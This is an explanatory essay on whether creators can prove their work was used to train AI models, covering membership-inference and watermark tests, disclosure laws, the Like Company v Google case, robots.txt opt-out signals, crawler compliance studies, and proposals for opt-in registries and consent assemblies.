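Removing an artist's files from the training data may not remove the artist's work from it. Yavuz asked Dai what would happen if a developer left out all of David Hockney's paintings, including *A Bigger Splash*. Dai said a model might still generate something like that painting from parodies and glimpses of it in other pictures. Melcher makes the same point about reproductions and crops. If a model learned Hockney's composition from copies of his painting, its output would still depend on his work, even if removing his own files did not change the output.

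The argument helps a developer more when the only issue is whether an ordinary, loosely similar output copied a particular work. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) reports law professor James Grimmelmann's view that reliable attribution could have distinguished copying from coincidence. Because attribution will probably fail for the models that matter, he expects courts to need other ways of assessing copying.

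Gifford thinks companies should redesign their models so they can show that outputs are not derived from individual people or works. With an ensemble, a developer could keep generating pictures until one had a small enough radius. This might protect a creator from near-copies, but it would not secure consent to training. It would also reward developers for collecting more data, since a larger training set makes each artist's influence harder to detect. Dai calls it "sort of ironic" that, if training counts as infringement, more infringement makes the output less infringing.

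A claim about the training itself does not depend on tracing the output. A download log or an employee's testimony could show that the developer copied Varga's pictures into its dataset, whether or not the fox would have looked different without them.

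## Can an outsider prove that a work was used in training?

Ines Varga has no download log and no witness inside the company. To show that the company trained on her 400 pictures, she has to work from the finished model and whatever the company lets her measure. She could try four methods.

| Method | How it works | What the developer must provide | What the creator must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
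| Membership test | Checks whether the model makes unusually small errors on one work | The model's errors or probabilities and, for the strongest versions, its training recipe | Comparable works that the developer certainly did not use |
| Dataset-level test | Pools the membership scores of a whole collection | The same, though some versions need only text answers | A whole set of comparable unused works |
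| Planted marker | Looks for traces of something the creator hid in the work | Text answers or probabilities, depending on the marker | A marked copy, published before the developer collected its data |
| Extraction | Gets the model to reproduce the work | Ordinary access to the model | Only the original work |

Researchers keep publishing new membership tests, but on large models these produce weak evidence about any single work. Most of the recent experiments use language models, so the works tested are documents.

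### Testing one work

The simplest membership test averages the log probabilities that a language model assigns to the words of a document, and classifies the document as training data if the average is high enough. But some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on them. A pancake recipe resembles so many others that almost any model will assign its words high probabilities.

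Stronger tests therefore compare the suspect model with reference models. The likelihood ratio attack, one of the strongest, trains some reference models with the document and others without it. It then checks whether the suspect model's error on the document is closer to the errors of the first group or the second. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works at scale, using more than 4,000 reference models, the largest with about a billion weights.

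The researchers measured success by the chance that the attack ranks a randomly chosen used document above a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. When the models made a single pass through their data, as is common in large training runs, the attack scored between 0.55 and 0.70, depending on the size of the model. More computing would not have helped much, because doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the score by only 0.2 per cent. Repeating the data did help. For one small model, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the researchers halved the dataset and trained on it twice.

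Varga could not afford thousands of reference models, and cheaper tests do worse. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the order of the training data. The researchers took a version of each model saved partway through training and compared texts from before that point with texts from after it. Since the order was random, the two groups should differ only in whether the model had trained on them. The researchers tried six published tests on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, and none ranked the texts significantly better than guessing.

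The most informative experiment so far gave the tester an advantage that no outsider would have. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the second stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. This stage covers 50 billion word pieces, and they replaced about 0.1 per cent of the text with their own documents. They drew these documents from 7,814 pairs, nearly all matched by source, length and how well the model could already predict them, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert. The institute's original run used the same data in the same order apart from the replacements, so it showed what the model would have been like without the inserted documents.

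Training on a document just once left a trace. In 85 per cent of the pairs of previously unseen documents, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner. But the average advantage was only about 2 per cent per word piece, and individual documents varied by more than that for other reasons. With the threshold set to falsely flag 1 per cent of unused documents, the test detected 3.8 per cent of the used ones. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8 per cent. Without a reference model, no test detected more than 1.6 per cent.

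Some documents were much easier to detect than others. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each source, they found 52 per cent of the short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but only 5.5 per cent of research papers. Detection also rose with repetition, from 6 per cent for papers inserted once to 14 per cent for those inserted twice, 41 per cent for four times and 79 per cent for eight. These figures are rough, because the repeated groups had only about 100 pairs each. They suggest that a text copied widely across the web is easier to detect than one that appears on a single site, which favours famous authors over obscure ones.

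The evidence remained after Banaei and colleagues turned the base model into a chatbot by repeating the institute's full recipe. The average effect was 89 per cent as large as before.

### What a positive result is worth

The effect of a 1 per cent false positive rate depends on how many of the tested works the developer used. Suppose a publisher checks 1,000 works with a test that detects 30 per cent of used works and wrongly flags 1 per cent of unused ones. If the developer used 100 of the works, the test correctly flags 30 and misses 70. It also flags nine of the 900 unused works, so 30 of the 39 flags are correct.

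If the developer used only ten of the works, the test finds three of them and wrongly flags about ten others, so only about three of 13 flags are right, although the test has not changed. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation with the 3.8 per cent detection rate from the OLMo experiment.

| Detection rate | Works used, out of 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Uses missed |
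|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 9 | 77% | 70 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 9.9 | 23% | 7 |
| 3.8% | 100 | 3.8 | 9 | 30% | 96.2 |
| 3.8% | 10 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 4% | 9.6 |

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are wrong. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that keeps this share below a chosen limit and can be added to existing tests. Under a strict limit, a weak test may flag few or no documents. Banaei and colleagues set a limit of 5 per cent with a different procedure, and their basic test could then not flag any document as used in training, even when half of the candidates had been.

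The same arithmetic applies to a dispute over one work. A flag multiplies the odds of use by a factor equal to the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. This factor is 30 for the first test and 3.8 for the second. If a judge starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the work was used, a flag raises that probability to 97 per cent with the first test and 79 per cent with the second.

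A negative result from the second test would lower the probability that the work was used in training only from 50 to 49 per cent. So a developer can't clear itself with such a test either.

### Why the false positive rate is unknown

A judge might find 79 per cent persuasive in an American civil case, where claimants usually need only show that their account is more likely true than not. But the figure assumes a false positive rate of 1 per cent. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody outside the company behind a commercial model can establish that rate.

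Varga's expert could in principle measure how often the test wrongly flags her fox by retraining the same model many times without it. But the expert doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact method, and could not pay for the retraining. The usual substitute is to test other works that the developer certainly did not use. These works have to resemble the fox in every way that affects the score, or the comparison is misleading. Zhang and colleagues examine three places to find such works.

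Works published after the developer finished collecting data were certainly not used in training, but they differ from older works. One well-known benchmark compared Wikipedia articles written before 2017 with articles written after the start of 2023. Wang and colleagues report in *CheckMIABench* that another team trained a simple program to distinguish the two groups by their words. Without querying any language model, it recognised 94.7 per cent of the older articles and mistook 5 per cent of the newer ones for older ones. A test that succeeds on this benchmark may therefore be detecting an article's age rather than whether it was used in training.

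Works published just before and just after the collection date are more alike, but comparing them can only support claims about works from those few weeks. The developer may also have copied a particular site a year earlier, and so used none of that site's works from either side of the date. Some developers add newer material later, so works published after the date may also have been used.

The third option is to use a creator's own unpublished work. Varga's expert would compare her published foxes with unpublished ones from the same sketchbooks. She probably published the foxes she liked best, so the two groups differ from the start. Publication itself creates a second problem, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with *Harry Potter*. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that included "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on her books would still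 predict "Harry Potter" more easily, because it had trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction about him. Imitations of Varga's published foxes could similarly make those foxes easier for a model to predict, even if it had never trained on her originals.

A developer's lawyer could use a test's false positives to challenge it in court. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes an auditor who presents test results to a judge. The developer responds by running the same test on similar works that it did not use, and the test flags many of those too.

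Zhang and colleagues show that the error rate is unknown, but a high score could still add weight to other evidence. Courts hear witnesses whose error rates nobody has measured. It would be wrong, though, to tell a judge that there was only a 1 per cent chance of a mistake.

A developer could supply a reliable set of comparable unused works from its own records, but it could also look up Varga's fox in those records, which would make the test unnecessary. A similar problem arises with open models. Banaei and colleagues found that a reference model trained on the same data in a different order was nearly as useful as their ideal one. An outsider could build such a model only if the developer had published the data, and could then search the data directly.

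### Testing a whole collection

Because Varga has hundreds of pictures, weak signals from each can add up to a strong one. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) explains that a dataset-level test combines membership tests on many samples to decide whether a developer used the collection. Averaging across the works partly cancels out the differences between them but leaves the effect of training.

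The number of works needed depends on how large that effect is compared with the variation. Let *d* be the average difference in score between a used work and its unused partner, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting use, with a 5 per cent false positive rate, a tester needs roughly this many pairs:

number of pairs ≈ (2.5 / d)²

In the OLMo experiment *d* was 0.71, which means 13 pairs are needed. By comparison, testing single documents caught only 3.8 per cent of them. With a weaker reference, the published version of the model from before this stage of training, *d* fell to 0.27 and the number of pairs needed rose to 87. If results for text carry over to images, Varga has more than enough pictures in either case.

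An outsider may not have suitable unused works to compare with the work in question. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 research papers that they had not added to the training data with unused posts from Stack Exchange. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials, because training on other research papers had made all research papers easier to predict. This indirect effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of training on a particular paper. Testing more papers would not have helped, because they would all have shifted in the same direction.

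Few creators set aside a matching collection of unpublished work. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) adds that any works a creator discloses for the test could end up in future training data, and that a dishonest owner could choose mismatched works to make an innocent developer look guilty. It proposes that a neutral arbiter instead generate artificial works in the creator's style for comparison. These may also differ from the real works, so the method has to correct for that difference.

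Other researchers have reduced what the tester needs from the developer. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* introduces a test that uses only a model's text answers. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) describes CatShift, which uses services that let customers train a model further on their own material. The tester trains the model on the disputed collection and measures how much its answers change. They tend to change more if the collection was in the original training data. CatShift does not need access to probabilities, but the tester still has to compare the result with that for a collection the developer certainly did not use.

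### Planting a marker before publication

A creator can avoid the search for comparable works by randomly generating the comparison set herself before she publishes. Suppose Varga generates 1,000 meaningless strings of characters, picks one at random, and hides it in the code of the web page that shows her fox. She gives the full list to a notary. Later, her expert measures how well a language model predicts each string. If the model was not trained on the published string, that string has at most a 1 per cent chance of ranking among the ten that the model predicts best.

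Researchers call such a string a canary. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the creator draws from *n* strings and accepts any rank up to *k* as evidence of training, the false positive rate is at most *k*/*n*. This holds because the draw has no effect on a model that never trained on the page. Such a model may rank some strings above others, but not because Varga picked them. Nobody quotes or imitates a meaningless string, which also removes the *Harry Potter* problem.

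The proof limits false accusations but does not guarantee that the test will find anything. One string on one page may leave no measurable trace, and a developer that cleans its data may delete hidden text. Detecting Varga's string would show only that the developer had collected the page, because the string is separate from the picture.

A watermark is a marker placed in the work itself. For text, a program can use a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then use green words slightly more often when it rewrites a document. A model trained on enough of this text will also tend to use green words more often. In one example that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, a passage expected to have about nine green words had 28, which would happen by chance about seven times in 100 trillion.

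The method works only if a large share of the training data is watermarked. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected watermarks when as little as 5 per cent of the training text contained them. Varga's 400 pictures would be 0.00002 per cent of two billion pictures. Watermarks are therefore more promising for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a much smaller collection. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) reports significant detections from a model's outputs alone after watermarking about half of the fine-tuning data. The signal is weaker when the task calls for short or predictable answers, because these leave little choice between green and red words.

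*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that inserts invisible characters into documents without changing the visible text. The characters form pairs of a cue and a reply. An auditor enters only the cue, and a model that trained on the document may produce the invisible reply. When 40 marked documents made up 4 per cent of the fine-tuning collection, the test detected 96.7 per cent of uses and produced no false positives.

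These are much better results than any membership test has achieved on large models. They may help an archive that licenses a few thousand documents check whether a customer has broken the terms.

Unlike a marker, extraction works for material already online, provided the model has memorised it. If a model given a short prompt continues a news article word for word for several sentences, chance is not a plausible explanation, because so many other continuations were possible. Zhang and colleagues put the false positive rate at about *p*/*u*, where *p* is the number of prompts tried and *u* the number of plausible outputs. They simplify by assuming that those outputs were about equally likely beforehand. The result is weaker evidence if the prompt contains most of the article or if many sites quote the text.

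The tester also has to rule out retrieval, since a chatbot may have fetched the article a second before reproducing it.

### *Like Company v Google*

The distinction between training and retrieval shaped the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice, Like Company's lawsuit over Google's Gemini chatbot. At the hearing, a judge asked whether Google accepted that language models risk memorising text. According to Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News, Google's lawyer conceded that nobody could rule it out completely, but said there was no evidence that this model had reproduced specific articles. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had already called the Hungarian court's request for a ruling "factually murky".

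On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised rejecting the questions about training, partly because of the lack of evidence that Google had trained its models on the articles. His other reason was that the press publishers' right covers the "online use" of a press publication, and training is not such a use. A membership test could have helped only with the lack of evidence.

Szpunar nevertheless discussed whether training is lawful, while warning that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. He concluded that training involves copying protected works, but the Court of Justice of the European Union reports that he thinks the text and data mining exception generally permits this copying.

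Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 premises about the market in the opinion and finds no source for 18 of them. The central premise is that publishers can bargain with companies such as Google, but no competition authority has found this to be true.

The judges have begun deliberating but have not yet ruled. If they leave the training questions for another case, the claimant in that case will need better evidence than Like Company had.

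### Making developers disclose what they used

Legislators and courts have several ways to make developers search or describe their own files, but only people who sue can use the strongest one.

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant records from the other through a process called discovery. Authors and the *New York Times* used it against OpenAI, and their experts inspected training data on computers that the company had secured. In *Bartz*, discovery exposed the pirated library that led to Anthropic's settlement. Unlike a membership test, such records can show which file a developer copied, when, and from where.

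The main objection to relying on discovery is that it requires a lawsuit, which many artists cannot afford. Confidentiality orders can also stop one claimant's experts from telling other artists what they found. European courts can also order a party to produce specific evidence, but only after the claimant presents reasonably available evidence supporting the claim. The difficulties Like Company faced suggest that this requirement can be a real obstacle when the developer holds the records.

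Public disclosure rules give creators some information about training data without a lawsuit. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers have until August 2027 to do so for older models. The European Commission's template calls for developers to list their main datasets and name the websites from which they scraped the most content. For most developers, this means the top 10 per cent of scraped sites.

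Rightsholders object that such a summary is too general to identify a work. Varga's own website would probably be too small to appear. The portfolio platform might be listed, but that would not show whether the developer had copied her 40 portraits from it. Developers object that a more detailed list would reveal trade secrets. Listing billions of works would also take resources, as Geddes points out.

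California's A.B. 2013, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar weakness. It requires developers to describe the sources of their training data in general terms on their websites, and to state whether the sources include copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed them. A developer that trained a model on much of the public web will almost certainly have to say that it used copyrighted material, but Varga can't learn from that whether her fox was included. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. A.B. 412 would have let owners ask about individual works, but it did not get through the California Senate.

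### Presuming that the developer used the work

A presumption of use would make the developer bear the consequences when evidence is missing. French senators introduced a bill of this kind in December 2025, and the Senate passed it in April 2026, but it also needed the National Assembly's approval to become law. Under the bill, a claimant would have to point to something in how the developer built the system, or in its output, that made use of the work plausible. The court would then presume that the developer had used the work unless the developer proved otherwise.

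In a March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament asked for a rebuttable presumption that a work was used in training when the developer has not met its transparency duties. The resolution doesn't change the law, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation, and the Commission may not be receptive. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, reports that Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen has insisted that the text and data mining exception covers AI training.

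Under the French approach, a membership score too weak to prove use might still make it plausible, and the developer would then have to check its files. This would also lead to many mistaken claims. In the example with ten used works, the developer never used about ten of the 13 flagged works. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much work it takes the developer to answer a claim. A developer with orderly records could rebut most false claims quickly.

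The main objection to a presumption of use is that some developers cannot prove they didn't use a work. A company that built its model on somebody else's dataset, or deleted its files years ago, may have no way to show that Varga's fox was not in its training data. The presumption would then hold it responsible for works it never used. A legislature could reduce the unfairness by applying the presumption only to data collected after a record-keeping duty begins, but that would exclude most of the works already used to train today's models.

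Even a presumption that worked perfectly would not make the use unlawful. Under Szpunar's reading of the exception, the lawfulness of the use could depend on whether someone had validly reserved the rights in Varga's pictures before the developer copied them.

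## Do opt-out signals express creators' choices, and would collective consent do better?

EU law treats reserving a work from text and data mining as the rightsholder's decision. In practice, the reservation is a few lines of code on a website, and someone other than the rightsholder often writes them. The portfolio platform does this for Ines Varga's 40 portraits.

### How a website states an opt-out

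The oldest signal is a rule in robots.txt addressed to a named crawler. To refuse OpenAI's training crawler, Varga would write `User-agent: GPTBot` on one line and `Disallow: /` on the next. She would have to repeat this for every other developer's crawler, including new ones as they appear. She could address all crawlers at once, but that would also exclude search engines.

A Content Signal states which uses a website's owner permits, without naming crawlers. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, introduced the format in 2025 as an extra line in robots.txt. The line `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` permits search indexing but not AI training.

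A group at the World Wide Web Consortium designed the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) specifically for text and data mining. A site owner can put a reservation in a separate file, in the information the server sends with each page, or in the page's own code. A reservation can therefore cover a single page, and the owner can attach detailed licence terms.

None of these signals blocks a download. Robots.txt rules "are not a form of access authorization", according to the standard that defines the format (quoted in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, 2026).

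The signals are also tied to a location on the web, while copyright protects a work wherever it appears. If a fan reposts Varga's fox on a blog with no opt-out, a crawler that obeys every signal it finds can still collect it. A TDMRep reservation can be embedded in the image file, but platforms that strip provenance records from uploads may remove it too.

In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that gave each visiting crawler different invented details, such as a different home town for the same person. They then asked 18 chatbots about the sites and used the answers to work out which crawler had supplied each detail. Chatbots often repeated details that only search engines' crawlers had received. Once a search index held a copy of a site's content, blocking AI crawlers or even taking the site offline did little to keep that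 content out of the answers. The experiment tested retrieval, but developers also train on copies that other people collected.

Many artists cannot set an opt-out signal. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) surveyed 203 professional artists, of whom 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt. It also examined more than 1,100 artists' websites and found that most used hosting services that don't let customers edit the file. Among the artists who could edit it, fewer than 17 per cent refused AI crawlers. A missing signal may therefore mean that an artist agrees to training, doesn't care, has never heard of the file or has no way to change it.

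### Who sets the signals

The largest study of who writes these signals suggests that the presence of a signal can be just as hard to interpret. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) began with lists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains from Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose web archive is a major source of AI training data. In October 2026, Lawenda's crawler reached 3,445,751 of these sites and collected their robots.txt files, TDMRep files and other signals. To work out who had written each one, Lawenda compared the robots.txt files with templates that web platforms supply to customers, and looked for identical files on different sites.

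Only 45,837 of the sites, or 1.33 per cent, opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic. Platforms and hosting companies had set 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs and 71 per cent of the Slovak ones by default, compared with 15 to 20 per cent in the other three countries.

The online shop platform Shoptet accounts for most of the Czech and Slovak figures. Its settings page has separate choices for search, AI answers and AI training, with refusal of training already selected. Archived copies of 25 shops show that the resulting opt-out line appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026, which suggests that Shoptet added it to all its shops in one update. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 per cent.

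| Platform | How the opt-out works | Share of its sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish online shops) | On unless the merchant changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian online shops) | Refusal of training already selected | 60.3–67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the customer switches it on | 0.32–2.09% |
| Squarespace | Off until the customer switches it on | 0.19% |

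The gap probably arises mostly because people leave the default setting alone. The platforms have different kinds of customers, which may explain some of it, but Polish shopkeepers are unlikely to be 500 times more opposed to AI training than Squarespace's customers. The shopkeepers' platform refuses training by default and Squarespace allows it, so the signal from a site whose owner has never opened the settings page doesn't show what the owner thinks.

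Lawenda calls this **delegated consent**, a consent signal that a platform or other intermediary sets on behalf of its users. The study did not ask site owners whether they knew about the setting or agreed with it. Even owners who knew and agreed may not hold the copyright in everything on their sites. For example, an online shop often displays photographs that belong to a manufacturer.

The figures for platform defaults also need correcting, because Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, so lists made from its archive leave out many of the sites that refuse it. Lawenda checked the effect in Slovakia, where the registry publishes every domain name, by drawing 10,000 names at random. Of the sites that responded, 4.30 per cent opted out, compared with 2.94 per cent on the Common Crawl list. Platform defaults accounted for 71 per cent of the opt-outs on that list and 30 per cent in the random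 sample, which is still a large share. Figures from the main lists are therefore too low for the proportion of Slovak sites that opt out and too high for the proportion of those opt-outs that come from platform defaults.

In the sample Lawenda checked, software had apparently generated 43 per cent of the files that matched no template, so even these files are not always an owner's own work.

Popular sites opt out more often than others. Sites on a widely used popularity ranking were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to refuse training as unranked sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in the ranking's top 10,000, 31.3 per cent refused. These sites may care more about AI training, or they may have staff who know how to edit the file.

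The law is unsettled on whether a platform's default counts as the rightsholder's reservation. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeal court treated an image agency's reservation as the photographer's own because the agency was his licensee under a contract. Varga's portfolio platform could make a similar argument if its terms authorised it to reserve her rights, though the argument would be weaker if she had never seen the setting. If a court rejected such defaults, 78 per cent of the opt-outs on the Czech list would lose their legal basis.

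A platform could get better evidence of what its customers want by asking them when they sign up. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. But only the site owner sees the question, so Cloudflare would ask the portfolio platform, not Varga.

### Whether crawlers comply

Even if a signal expresses a creator's choice, it protects her only if crawlers comply. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested compliance in early 2025 on a busy website belonging to their university. Every two weeks, they replaced the site's robots.txt file with a stricter version. One version left a single section open to most crawlers, and the final version closed the whole site. They then calculated the share of each crawler's requests that the file had permitted.

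| Crawler | Purpose | Permitted requests, one section open | Permitted requests, whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training | 30.5% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Fetching pages for users | 13.1% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | Search | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Training | 0% | 2.8% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers stayed out when the whole site was closed to crawlers. Earlier research cited in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) also found that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all complied. ByteDance's crawler mostly did not comply, and the company had not promised that it would.

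The experiment covered one website and only crawlers that identified themselves. A crawler posing as an ordinary browser would not appear in the table, and someone else could have used a well-known crawler's name. The results are good evidence that some large developers respect a complete refusal. They provide little evidence about partial refusals, which GPTBot seemed to handle badly, or about anonymous crawlers.

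More recently, Chen, Canini and colleagues tested retrieval in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026). Between September and November 2026, they set up websites and asked AI services questions that required reading them. For 99.9 per cent of its page requests, Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the previous hour. The researchers never saw OpenAI's or xAI's fetchers request the file. xAI's fetcher also identified itself as an ordinary browser, so a site owner could not have refused it by name. OpenAI says robots.txt rules may not apply when a user's question prompts the visit.

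The test websites allowed every crawler, so no crawler ignored a refusal in this experiment. But a fetcher cannot follow rules it never reads, unless another of the company's crawlers passes them on. ChatGPT-User stayed out of the closed university website in early 2025, so OpenAI appears to have changed its practice since then.

Even if a developer's own crawler obeyed every opt-out signal, that would not cover data that somebody else collected. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues at Sony AI, 2026) cites a study of CommonPool, a large public dataset of images and text. The study found hundreds of millions of items that carried copyright or do-not-scrape notices.

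### No agreed standard

With a common standard, rightsholders would at least know which signal to use, and developers would know which signals to check. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the European Commission consulted on protocols for reserving rights, but Lawenda reports that it had not published a list of accepted ones by October. The EU's code of practice for AI developers does not set a common standard either, because reservations made in other suitable forms remain effective.

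National laws set different requirements for opt-outs. Germany accepts a reservation for online works only in machine-readable form. Poland also requires metadata, while Slovakia's law specifies no form. A lower court in Hamburg suggested that an ordinary sentence on a website might count as machine-readable, but the appeal court called the question disputed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing in that case for September 2026 and had not ruled by October.

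An Amsterdam court found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. If other courts agree, many existing files may also be insufficient. Among the sites on Lawenda's lists that refused crawlers by name, between 20 and 42 per cent, depending on the country, named only one company's crawlers.

Engineers are also trying to expand what a signal can express. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has a draft called AI Preferences that would let owners give separate answers for training, AI outputs and search. *terms.txt* (2026) goes further and proposes a protocol for consent and payment. It notes that site owners single out GPTBot more than any other AI crawler, both to refuse it and to allow it. This suggests they want different things from AI companies, and a file that can only allow or refuse a crawler gives them no way to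 bargain.

A better vocabulary for opt-out signals would help Varga on her own website, but not with a fan's copy of her fox or a platform that made the choice for her.

### Could anyone give informed consent?

Even if Varga set every signal herself and every developer complied, her permission would mean little unless she could tell what she was agreeing to. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that people asked to allow AI training usually can't, and they divide the difficulty into three parts.

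They call the first the scope problem. Many people don't know that anyone is using their data. Clearview AI, for example, collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites for a facial recognition system without telling the people pictured. Those who do know cannot foresee everything a generative model might produce, as with the voice actor's audiobook recordings.

The temporality problem is that people give permission once, while the model keeps changing. Developers train it further, and other companies adapt it for new purposes. Its outputs spread online and become training data for later models. A company that wants to ask people again may not have the original dataset, so it may not know whom to ask.

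The autonomy trap is that consenting now can reduce a person's choices later. Someone who agrees to the use of her financial history may help build a system that denies her a loan, and someone who contributes recordings may help build an imitation of her that speaks for her in public.

Pistilli and Trevelin conclude from the scope problem that informed consent becomes impossible. This is convincing when someone permits "AI training" in general, but less so when the permission is narrow, because people can understand a type of use without foreseeing every instance of it. A voice actor who allows only audiobooks has made a reasonably informed choice, provided the company keeps to it. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, has signed agreements with two voice companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ, that give actors some say over how the companies use their voices. Pistilli and Trevelin's doubts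 about how much these agreements can protect actors are mainly about enforcement.

A narrow agreement does less to solve the temporality problem, because changing the agreement doesn't remove the recordings' influence from the model. The autonomy trap matters most for data about people, so it applies more to Varga's portrait clients than to her fox illustrations. An illustrator who licenses her work may help train a model that clients later use instead of hiring her, but she can foresee that risk and ask to be paid for taking it.

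Two recent proposals respond to these doubts. One would let each rightsholder decide much smaller questions. The other would give a small group enough time to understand a large question, then have it decide for everyone else.

### Opt-in that varies by use

Hutiri and colleagues want permission to depend on what a user asks the model to make. Their design, like Sony AI's earlier one for paying musicians, treats silence as refusal and checks permission before the model generates anything. Unlike Sony AI's, it also covers requests that mention an artist's name, voice or style.

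Suppose a user types "Create a song from 'Rolling in the Deep' with Grimes's voice". One program identifies the song and the singer. A second program looks both up in a consent registry, a database where rightsholders record what they allow, for how long and under what conditions. In this example, Grimes allows people to use her voice only with their own original music. "Rolling in the Deep" isn't in the registry, which counts as a refusal. The system declines the request and suggests that the user upload a song of their own.

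Grimes's conditions in the example come from a real pilot she ran with the companies CreateSafe and TuneCore. The automatic checks are still only a design. Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how accurately software could check requests against such conditions, and that users may try to trick the software.

This design partly solves the scope problem, because the artist decides which kinds of output to allow instead of deciding on training in general. It also helps with the temporality problem, since she can change her conditions and the system will apply them to the next request. It could also cover an artist's style, but because copyright generally does not protect style, a developer would usually have no legal duty to check the registry before imitating it.

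A request for a fox "in the style of Ines Varga" would trigger a check, but a request for "a fox in a raincoat, ink and watercolour" would not, because it names nobody, even if the model learned to draw such foxes from her work. Hutiri and colleagues accept that nobody can give permission on behalf of a whole genre. They suggest guiding users from general requests to particular artists who have opted in, though this could favour artists who are already famous.

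Nor does the design replace consent to training, where Hutiri and colleagues agree that a rightsholder can only say yes or no.

No majority can overrule an individual artist, since the registry stores each rightsholder's own conditions. But many works have several rightsholders, and the proposal leaves open how to resolve conflicts between them, such as when a singer allows a use and the songwriter refuses.

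### Consent assemblies

A consent assembly would be a randomly chosen group of people who study a proposed use of data and decide on behalf of a larger population whether to permit it. Lin Kyi, who led the interviews with 20 creative workers, developed the idea with specialists in fields including citizens' assemblies and internet governance. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an assembly could work. Its starting point is that people cannot study every request for their data, and that data about one person often reveals something about others.

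A regulator or company would first submit a written request for consent. The organiser, perhaps a data protection authority, would then choose members by the method used for existing citizens' assemblies:

1. It invites 10,000 to 30,000 people at random.
2. It draws lots among those who accept to choose about 30 to 200 members, so that the group matches the population in age, gender and other respects.
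3. Members hear from the company, independent experts and campaign groups.
4. They discuss the request with a neutral facilitator and can negotiate conditions with the company.
5. They accept the request, accept it with conditions or reject it. The organiser passes on only recommendations that at least 75 per cent of members support.

A new assembly would meet if the technology or the law changed.

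One of the paper's two invented examples concerns generative AI. A start-up offers to pay several online platforms for pictures their users uploaded. Years earlier, the users had agreed that the platforms could share data with third parties. The assembly includes people who never uploaded anything, because they may appear in other people's photographs. It rejects the request, reasoning that users could not have foreseen generative AI when they agreed.

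The assembly has an advantage over a copyright licence because it includes people who appear in the pictures. Varga's clients would have no say in licensing the 40 portraits, but people like them could sit in the assembly.

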